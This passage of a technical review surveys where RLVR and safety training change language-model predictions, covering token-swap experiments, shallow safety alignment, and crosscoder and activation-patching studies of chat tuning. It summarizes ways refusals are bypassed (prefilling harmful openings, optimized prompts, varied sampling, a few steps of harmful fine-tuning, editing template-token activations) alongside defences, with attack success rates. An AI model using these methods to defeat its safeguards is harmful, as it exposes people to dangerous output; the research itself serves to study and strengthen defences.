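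where the left side compares the probabilities of whole responses and $N$ is the expected number of positions without a swap. At a threshold of zero the mixed model is identical to the supplier, so its accuracy must be the same too. A low threshold with unlimited swaps will usually bring it close.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested four pairs of base and RLVR-trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The base model wrote by greedy decoding, and the trained model's first choice replaced the base model's wherever the two differed. This recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly, but it had to, because both models write the same token everywhere else and the procedure therefore reproduces the trained model's response word for word.

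In these four pairs, the trained model's first choice differed from the base model's at only about 1 to 4% of positions, so there were few swaps. The experiment's design guarantees neither this small number nor the result under a limited budget of swaps, when the base model has to finish alone. In the Qwen Pilot Team's experiments, even the first few inserted tokens could raise accuracy measurably, and accuracy rose steadily, with no sudden jump, as the budget grew. This suggests the benefit is spread over many decisions.

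Two control experiments show that both the position and the choice of token matter in these swaps. When the Qwen Pilot Team swapped in DAPO's tokens at random positions, accuracy rose only slowly with the number of replacements. Akgül and colleagues made replacements where the models disagreed, but used a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens. This did no better than the base model alone and often did worse.

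The reverse experiment is a little harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar token might lower accuracy just by disrupting the trained model. The base model's substitutes were mostly sensible words, so disruption is less likely to be the whole explanation. But accuracy on AIME 2025 ended slightly below the base model's level, so disruption may account for a small part of the fall.

### Why one token can redirect a solution

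A language model's probability of writing a whole response is the product of its probabilities at each step:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model conditions each token on all the tokens before it, so one changed token can affect the rest of a solution. In a counting problem, for example, "First" might lead the model to count the cases directly, while "Instead" might lead it to count the unwanted cases and subtract them from the total. After either word, the base and trained models may produce nearly the same arithmetic. In that case, one word causes the difference in the final answer, even though hundreds of later tokens also differ between the two solutions.

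Small improvements at such points also compound over a long solution. Suppose a problem requires 20 sound choices and the base model makes each with probability 0.88, independently. It will then solve the problem about 8% of the time. Raising the probability of each choice to 0.933 raises the success rate to 25%, roughly the gain that SimpleRL made on AIME 2024. This example is simplified, since real choices are not independent and a model can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it.

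In this illustration, the JS divergence at each choice is only about 0.004, far below the thresholds in the main experiments. A gain of this size could therefore come from many small changes that cross-sampling would leave out. In the models tested, however, swapping tokens only at the larger disagreements was enough to recover the gain.

Many of the substitutions in *Sparse but Critical* swapped words that a human reader would consider equivalent, yet they led to different continuations and different accuracy. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences. A list of important words would therefore be of little use without their contexts.

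### How new the preferred tokens are

The evidence mostly suggests that RLVR improves a model by making it select better among tokens that were already likely under the base model, rather than by making it write tokens that the base model would almost never write. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was already the base model's top token, so training had changed the probabilities but not which token ranked first.

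In the model pairs Akgül and colleagues studied, the trained model's top-ranked token fell outside the base model's top five at only 0.01 to 0.12% of all positions. They conclude that RLVR selects among existing options and does not teach new capabilities. Rank is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because even the base model's second-ranked token can have a probability near zero.

Under DAPO, about 5% of the trained model's top tokens at high-divergence positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, compared with almost none under SimpleRL. If the same 5% applied to the roughly 410 swaps per response that DAPO needed on AIME 2024, each response would contain about 20 such tokens. A solution that depended on three of them, each with a probability of 0.01, would come up about once in a million attempts, so the base model would contain that solution only in a very weak sense.

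The Qwen Pilot Team suggests that these rare promotions may matter for reasoning, since the stronger of its two trained models had more of them. In a companion study from the same team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but kept the least probable tokens out of its practice solutions. Even a mild filter, which allowed only the tokens that together made up the top 95% of the probability, substantially reduced the final accuracy. This shows that training makes use of unlikely tokens, but it does not isolate the value of those that training promoted, because the filter also removed unlikely tokens that led to wrong answers, from which the model could have learned what to avoid.

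### Uncertainty as a guide to the important positions

Cross-sampling needs both models to find the important positions. The base model's uncertainty might be enough to find them without the trained one. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x P(x) \ln P(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and higher when the probability is spread evenly over more tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it at over a million positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems. Half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, while 20% were above 0.672. High-entropy tokens were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "however", "because" and "suppose". Low-entropy tokens were often word endings or parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking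 tokens" because the solution can continue in several directions from them.

They tested this idea by changing the sampling temperature separately at high-entropy and low-entropy positions. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy more at the high-entropy positions. Raising it did more harm at the low-entropy positions, where it could turn the text into nonsense. The high-entropy positions also stayed largely the same during training. After 1,360 steps of DAPO on Qwen3-14B, the base and trained models shared 86.67% of their top 20% of positions by entropy.

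Wang and colleagues then trained models with the learning signal from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. For Qwen3-32B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.8% with ordinary DAPO to 63.5%, and on AIME 2025 from 45.6% to 56.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the average over six mathematics benchmarks hardly changed, from 53.7% to 54.2%. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with the high-entropy tokens alone, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues consider the result less convincing.

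Cross-sampling limits the positions where the finished model supplies tokens. This experiment instead computes training updates only from forking tokens, and because all positions use the same weights, those updates can change predictions anywhere. The restricted training also made responses longer. Qwen3-32B's average length on AIME 2024 rose from about 9,600 tokens to 12,200, and the extra reasoning may explain some of its gain.

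A smaller training experiment in *Sparse but Critical* gives less support to the idea that only certain positions are worth training on, because emphasizing opposite kinds of positions helped by almost the same amount. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra weight on positions where its predictions were changing most, and separately on those where they were changing least. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 45.05% with the first weighting and 44.92% with the second, against 42.48% for ordinary DAPO.

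High entropy and high divergence also overlap only partly. SimpleRL's changes fell mainly at positions where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO changed many predictions about which it had been confident. Huang and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which of the base model's tokens to replace on AIME 2024. A rule based on entropy needed the most replacements to match the trained model's accuracy, one based on KL divergence needed fewer, and one based on the signed difference

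$$\Delta \log p = \ln P_{\text{trained}}(y) - \ln P_{\text{base}}(y)$$

needed the fewest, at around 10% of tokens. Here $y$ is the token that the base model has just drawn, and the rule replaces it if the difference is strongly negative. In the earlier example, "so" has a difference of +0.59 and "but" has −1.61, so only "but" is at risk of replacement. The divergence rule steps in whichever word the base model drew. Some of the signed rule's advantage therefore probably comes from leaving alone tokens that the trained model also favours.

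Entropy can still be good enough in practice for choosing which tokens to replace. In another experiment by Akgül and colleagues, the trained model supplied the token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the four model pairs, came close for another, and improved on the base model for the other two. This result was not guaranteed, because the base model kept its own choice at every disagreement below the threshold.

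The trained model was still choosing the tokens, so Akgül and colleagues also developed ReasonMaxxer, a training method that doesn't use that model. The base model writes 20 solutions to each problem, and the method keeps 50 problems that have both correct and incorrect solutions. Training then makes the tokens at high-entropy positions more probable if they came from a correct solution and less probable otherwise. A penalty keeps the predictions at all other positions close to the base model's. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%, compared with 41.0% for SimpleRL and 48.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, another RLVR recipe. The estimated training costs were $5 for ReasonMaxxer, $600 for SimpleRL and $6,300 for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

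ReasonMaxxer shows that training restricted to a few uncertain positions can produce gains similar to those of some RLVR models, but it doesn't show that RLVR produced its gains in the same way. Its comparison also leaves out DAPO, whose gain over the base model on AIME 2024 was about twice SimpleRL's in the Qwen Pilot Team's tests. Scores from the two studies are hard to combine because SimpleRL's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 25.5% on AIME 2024 in one and 6.7% in the other.

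### The trained model behind the few tokens

Cross-sampling changes few tokens, but it requires running the whole trained model at every position. The experimenter uses the trained model's probabilities to compute the divergence, and uses its choice of token wherever the divergence is high. All the model's layers and weights contribute to those probabilities and choices. The 38 tokens that SimpleRL supplied per response may each depend on extensive internal changes, including changes in how the model processes the problem and the earlier steps.

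Two networks can make nearly identical predictions at a position through different computations, especially where the prefix leaves little choice, as in the middle of an equation. In nudging, a small tuned model supplies occasional words to a much larger base model. The two models have weight matrices of different sizes, so the small number of inserted words is not evidence that their weights differ only slightly.

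## Why are changes from safety training largest at the start of a response?

When a user asks for something dangerous, the first few words of the reply usually determine whether the model helps. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training works mainly by changing those words. They called this shallow safety alignment, in contrast to deep safety alignment, where a model would switch to refusing even after it had started to comply.

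### Measuring the change on harmful answers

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They took 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave both models in each family the same prefixes from these answers and compared their predictions for the next token. In both families, the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

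The significance of agreement between the two models late in a response depends on the text used to compare them. Lin and colleagues used the tuned model's own responses, which for a harmful request would normally be refusals. Agreement late in a refusal is harmless because both models are continuing to refuse, but if they agree late in a harmful answer, the chat model is predicting roughly what a model without safety training would predict.

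A model in this condition can seem safe. Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.2 and, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.1. Training that cuts the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged makes the full answer 2,000 times rarer. Ordinary testing would hardly ever produce it, but the model would still finish it one time in ten if something else supplied the beginning.

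Qi and colleagues also tested how a refusal's opening words affect the responses of models without safety training. The chat models' refusals usually began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers began the base models' responses with openings like these, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge the results. The table gives the share of responses judged harmful.

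| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, so supplying five words brought the base models close to the level that safety training achieves. Pretraining data contains many refusals, so base models can continue one once it has started. The opening is therefore enough to make most of their responses harmless, although this test alone doesn't show that the chat models depend on it.

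One way to test that dependence is to start a chat model's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time when five tokens were supplied and 57.0% when 40 were. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the KL profile would suggest. However, 43% of the responses were still not harmful with 40 tokens, so safety training may have had some effect at later positions too. The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful responses to only 68.6% of the requests, so measuring that effect would require its rate with the same beginnings.

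Qi and colleagues use the same idea to explain several other attacks, in which the attacker only has to get past the first few tokens. Some attacks search for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely, and others vary the sampling settings until a response happens to start without a refusal.

### How harmful fine-tuning changes the opening

Further fine-tuning can undo safety training within a few gradient steps (updates to the model's weights). Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% before this fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

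The first few positions had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and their predictions changed most from those of the original chat model. The loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the training token. If the chat model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. If it gives a later token 0.6, because the answer is already under way, the loss is 0.5. Training therefore acts most strongly on the opening tokens, whose low probability was also what kept the model from producing the rest of the answer.

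This experiment studies the removal of safety training, and its gradients may not resemble those of the original training. It also shows which predictions change but not which weights.

### Explanations from the training data

Qi and colleagues attribute this pattern to gaps in the training data. People write the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they rarely write half a harmful answer and then refuse to continue. The model therefore learns how to start a refusal but gets almost no training in stopping a harmful answer midway.

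RLHF could in principle fill this gap, because it scores the model's own responses, including bad ones. But once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize. If one response in 10,000 had a harmful opening, 100,000 responses to harmful requests would include only about ten from which the model could learn how to continue after one.

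On this account, safety training changes the model most at the start of a response because of the examples and samples used in training. A developer could change this pattern by using different examples and samples, while keeping the same architecture and loss function.

### Explanations from the training process

Two later studies look for a cause in how language models learn. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. They prove that, under certain assumptions, SFT and DPO barely change predictions late in a response because of this tendency.

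1. Given a request and enough of a response, the base model is nearly certain of the next token. This holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.
2. Training hardly moves a prediction that is nearly certain. When a token's logit rises slightly, its probability $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$.
3. Late positions therefore contribute little to the gradient, and the first update mostly changes early predictions.
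4. The late predictions are still nearly certain after that update, so the same reasoning applies to the next one, and so on to the end of training.

The base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens of each example changes the model little. The later tokens of the harmful answers that DPO trains the model to avoid are just as predictable, so training does little to make them less likely once such an answer has begun.

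The first step is the strong assumption that for any $\varepsilon$, however small, the next token's probability exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ from some position onwards. Lyu and colleagues checked this with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than approaching 1. They say this supports a softer version of the assumption but does not literally verify it.

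The proof is uninformative at a probability of 0.5. It limits the sensitivity of the predictions to the logits, measured as the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix of derivatives, to less than $2\varepsilon$. At a probability of 0.5, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the limit is 1, but this quantity is below 0.5 for any set of probabilities, so the limit rules nothing out. Because 0.5 is an average, the proof could still apply to those late tokens that the base model is almost sure of. For a typical late token, it is safer to claim only that learning would be slower than at earlier positions, not that it would stop. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, so it is about half as large for a token at 0.5 as for a token at 0.01.

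The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough, relative to the number of steps, that the weights cannot change much in total. Part of the conclusion is therefore built into the conditions, because small weight changes limit how much any prediction can change. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds at the early positions, and their proof does not cover RLHF, which the developers of Llama-2 and Gemma both used.

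In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation, that the learning signal weakens at later positions in the response. They suggest two mechanisms. The first is that later tokens depend on a longer context, so attention dilutes their gradients. The second is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the computations behind them receive gradients from many positions, whereas a late token contributes only to its own prediction.

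Neither mechanism clearly explains why late predictions should change less. In a transformer, the loss at position 200 passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at position 2, and attention reads earlier positions directly instead of through a chain of steps. Early computations also receive gradient from later predictions, but that gradient updates the same weights the model uses at position 200. If position alone weakened learning, SFT should also change late predictions less in other settings. Yet when the Qwen Pilot Team trained Qwen2.5-32B on example reasoning, divergence stayed elevated throughout the response.

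On Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at late ones. This extends the 2024 finding to a newer model but doesn't show which explanation is right. They also reduced the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, at every step of the response. When four tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, this cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that end in a harmful response) from 47.5% to 0.2%. Keeping later predictions away from the base model's clearly helps, regardless of why they were similar.

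The two accounts lead to different predictions for training data in which a refusal appears unexpectedly in the middle of a harmful answer. If training on late tokens changes the model little because they are predictable, this refusal should change it a lot. If late positions receive a weak training signal because they are late, the refusal should change it much less.

### Training a model to turn back

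Qi and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind as a remedy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half of the time, they trained it to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, with the number chosen at random. They also included harmless instructions with the chat model's original answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

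Divergence from the base model increased greatly at later positions in harmful answers. Attack success rates fell in every test, though by different amounts.

| Test on HEx-PHI requests | Original chat model | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompts optimized to defeat refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
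| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained about as useful as the original chat model. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, against 51.8% for the original. The new training also helped the model stay safe when it was later fine-tuned on a harmless task, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

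So few examples would be unlikely to have such an effect if late positions were inherently hard to train. A comparison by Lyu and colleagues suggests that the effect probably depended on where the refusals began, not just on the extra safety training. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training on the same requests, then supplied 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text, either at the start of the response or at a random point within a refusal. The ranges below are attack success rates across these lengths.

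| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful beginning | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied points | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Further training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, while training on refusals placed after harmful text produced large improvements. This favours the explanations based on data and predictability over the idea that training generally has less effect at later positions. The comparison does not test the original safety training, because every model in it had already undergone that training.

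The right-hand column also suggests that the weakness is not limited to the first few tokens. Even a long refusal gave little protection when harmful text appeared later in the response. The model tended to continue in the direction of the most recent text. Training on harmful beginnings reduced this problem, from 76.6% to 18.4% at the shortest length, but training on varied points worked much better. For each example, Lyu and colleagues chose from 32 candidate points the one where the current model most favoured continuing the harmful text over refusing.

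In both lower rows, the harmful text in training was always 50 tokens long, which may have limited the protection at other lengths. Qi and colleagues varied the length, and attack success rates in their study stayed below 5% up to 40 tokens. The two studies differ in other ways, including the balance between safety examples and ordinary instructions.

### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

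Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face a different problem, because the customer's data may weaken the refusals. If refusals depend mainly on the opening, it should be enough to protect the predictions there and let the rest change. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss function that limits learning separately at each position. It multiplies the usual SFT gradient at position $t$ by

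$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $r_t$ is the training token's current probability divided by its probability in the original chat model, and $\beta_t$ sets the strictness. At the start of training $r_t = 1$, so $w_t = 1$ and the model learns as usual. As the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, the weight falls.

They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as probable, its gradient is weighted by 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Learning then almost stops at positions two to five but continues nearly unhindered from the sixth onward. The table shows the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on different data.

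| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary SFT | SFT with early positions limited |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of complete obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The first two rows are attacks and the last three are ordinary uses. Gemma's chat version showed a similar contrast on harmful examples, with 81.6% under ordinary SFT and 1.9% with the limit. The limit mostly had little effect on performance in the ordinary tasks. Llama's score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 on summaries and from 99.1 to 98.5 on database queries. Its accuracy in mathematics fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, while Gemma's did not drop.

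These results are good evidence that the opening of a response controls much of the refusal behaviour in these models, because the limit barely restricted training on harmful text after the fifth token. The defence works only if the company runs the fine-tuning, since anyone who has the weights can use an ordinary loss instead.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects particular tokens instead of positions. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and compared its probabilities with the base model's at every position in its answers. They averaged the differences for each token in the vocabulary and used the averages to list 50 "safety tokens". The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and a comma.

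They then changed the scores of these tokens in the base model at every step. Adding 5 to each logit, which multiplies a token's odds by about 148, cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens instead raised the rate to 41.5%. Making the same changes to 50 random tokens had almost no effect. This is a weak control, because a random token is usually so improbable that neither change would often alter the text. The large boost could also have prevented some harmful answers by making the text incoherent. The smaller effect of blocking suggests that the base model often had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

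Their defence, PACT, adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the probabilities of the safety tokens move away from those of the original aligned model, at any position in the response. With up to 10% harmful data in the training set, attack success rates were 5.75 to 9.27% on one benchmark and 13.5 to 29.5% on another, while accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed close to that of normal fine-tuning. Many of the listed words often appear at the start of a refusal, so PACT may protect much the same predictions as a limit on changes at early positions. However, a word such as "but" can also begin a switch to refusal later in the response, which a limit on the first five positions would not protect.

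### Models that assess a request before answering

If safety training changes the start of a response most because its examples refuse at the first word, then a model trained to decide later should change most at a later point. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *SHALLOWDEFEND* for conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several messages. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. In the simpler of two versions, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its final label matches the known correct label for the conversation and a reply follows.

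Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe responses 59.9% of the time on average over five test sets. Instructions to use the new format raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. The models also refused more harmless requests. On one test, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the models before and after this training, with both following the new format's instructions. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then faded during the reply. This differs from the sharp early peak in the 2024 profiles, but the comparison is uncertain for two reasons. First, both starting models had already received ordinary safety training, so the profile shows only what the additional training changed. Second, the researchers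 compared the models on a response written without the new format, which contained no assessment or decision. They took the position of the decision from the models' own responses, so the peak is where a decision would normally come.

Their interventions are easier to interpret. They replaced the assessment and decision in responses to 104 harmful requests. When they inserted a decision to refuse, even the models without the additional training replied safely every time, much as the base models in the 2024 study did when given the opening of a refusal. When they inserted a decision to comply, the models without the additional training lost most of their safety, while those with it stayed much safer. The additional training had therefore changed how the models replied after a decision, as well as which decision they made.

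The change extended further into the reply in Llama than in Qwen. Ma and colleagues inserted a refusal, followed by part of a harmful reply. Before the additional training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the protection. After it, Llama's safety declined only gradually as the harmful text grew longer, while Qwen's was eventually no better than before. Training had largely moved the sensitive point from the first words of the response to the decision, a short passage on which the reply still depended heavily.

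This suggests that the location of the change depends on the form of the training responses and is not a fixed property of safety training. But general alignment tuning and RLVR for mathematics also change predictions most, on average, near the beginning of a response, where the model has more ways to continue. The older safety training differed in that it changed predictions little once a harmful answer had begun. The experiments with midway refusals show that training on different examples can correct much of this.

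The choice of reward may have a similar influence in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trained such models on 100 examples of assessing a request and then refusing it. It then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for a safety assessment in the reasoning, harmless content throughout, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning that used a single reward for a safe response. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the benchmark scores the reasoning separately from the answer.

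| Training | Safety score for answers | Safety score for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 71.8% | 24.6% |
| Single reward, GRPO | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| Single reward, PPO (another algorithm) | 97.4% | 46.0% |
| SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% |

With GRPO and a single reward, nearly all the answers became safe, but the reasoning hardly improved. Separate rewards improved both, although a high reasoning score is partly expected because the method rewards safety reasoning directly. PPO's result shows that the algorithm matters too. These scores measure behaviour, not the positions at which the predictions changed. They also come from the method's developers, as do the profile and interventions for ShallowDefend.

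## At which token positions do a model's internal activations change?

A chat model predicts the first word of its response from its activations at the last token before the response. That token belongs to the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns. If safety training has changed the first word from "Sure" to "Sorry", the activations at that token will normally have changed too. Output probabilities show only the end result at each position, so researchers have to compare activations before and after training to find where the change arises.

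The difference between two activations is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often break activations down into features, which are directions that correspond to something recognizable in the text, such as a request for a summary.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer.

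For each text $x$ and feature $j$, the crosscoder computes a single strength $f_j(x)$, which is zero or positive. It then reconstructs both models' activations from the same strengths:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature has one direction $d_j$ for the base model and another for the chat model, and the $b$ terms are constants. Training reduces the reconstruction errors while a sparsity rule keeps most strengths at zero. In this experiment, about 100 features were active at a time.

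The lengths of a feature's two directions indicate which model uses it:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long, and a value of 1 means the base model's direction has zero length. Features above 0.9 are classed as "chat-only", but chat tuning did not necessarily create the concepts they represent.

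### How the standard penalty mislabels features

The usual sparsity rule is the L1 penalty, which adds $\sum_j f_j(x)\,(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the training loss. Minder and colleagues found two ways it can produce false chat-only labels.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, its size in the activations is 4 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, and each unit of length adds 4 to the loss. For the chat model, the squared error plus the penalty is $(4-c)^2 + 4c$, which is lowest at a length of $c = 2$. For the base model, it is $(2-b)^2 + 4b$, which is lowest at $b = 0$. The feature then looks chat-only, although the base model also has it at half the size.

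The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder stores a shared feature separately for each model. One entry with two directions of length 1 adds $2f$ to the penalty at strength $f$. Two entries, each with one direction of length 1, also add $2f$ in total, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. The researchers found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

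To detect these errors, they find the multiplier that makes a chat-only feature best fit the base model's activations, then divide it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 0.5. Applying the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

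They also trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. This rule doesn't directly penalize length, and storing a shared feature twice uses up two of the limited places for active features. Most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only in the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of those labelled chat-only in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

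These features were often easy to interpret. One was strongly active for the question "When were you scared?" and much less active for "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model itself. Several others related to refusal but had different triggers. A feature for unethical statements based on stereotypes was active when a user expressed dislike of French people and inactive when a user asked how to build a bomb.

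Even a feature that passes the test may not be new, because the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an existing one that tuning made active in different situations.

### Template tokens as carriers of the change

Among the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. To test whether the activations there matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations on 512 conversations, changed some of them, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much of the chat model's behaviour was still missing by calculating the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own.

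Adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features removed 50% of the divergence over nine tokens near the start of the response, while adding the other half removed 6%. The researchers then used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This left a divergence of 0.507 over the same nine tokens and 0.239 over the full response, equal to or slightly lower than with the more chat-specific features. Template tokens therefore accounted for about half of the difference over those nine tokens.

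The nine tokens exclude the first word of the response. The model predicts that word at the last template token, so the transplant would automatically have made the prediction almost perfect.

The result may still overstate the role of template tokens. A base model has probably seen few conversations in this format, so its activations at those tokens may be unusually poor inputs for the chat model's upper layers. Replacing them could help a lot even if chat tuning had stored nothing special there. The test also uses the chat model's upper layers throughout, so it does not measure how training changed those layers.

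The features account for more of the difference between the models at the start of a response than later. Adding all of them removed 78% of the divergence over the nine early tokens but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it reconstructed.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the template's role in refusals by comparing prompts instead of models. They looked at the template tokens between the user's request and the response, because those before the request cannot contain information about it. They tested six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

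They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. When the request was harmful, attention at the last position tended to move from the request to the template tokens. They then copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured how much more likely the model became to comply. Copying activations at the template tokens had a larger effect than at the request. Changing only the template activations while the model wrote its response was also very effective at getting it to comply with an unchanged harmful request.

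Leong and colleagues conclude that safety training leaves models too reliant on a summary of the request held at the template tokens. Some reliance is unavoidable, since the model has to compute its first word there. Their finding that common jailbreak prompts strongly disturb the signs of harmfulness at these tokens is better evidence of a weakness. Their comparison of prompts shows what a chat model's decision depends on, but not how much of that dependence comes from fine-tuning, because a base model may also gather information at the end of a prompt. The transplant between base and chat models is better evidence of what fine-tuning contributes, although it covers chat behaviour in general, not just refusal.

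### Signs of harmfulness late in a response

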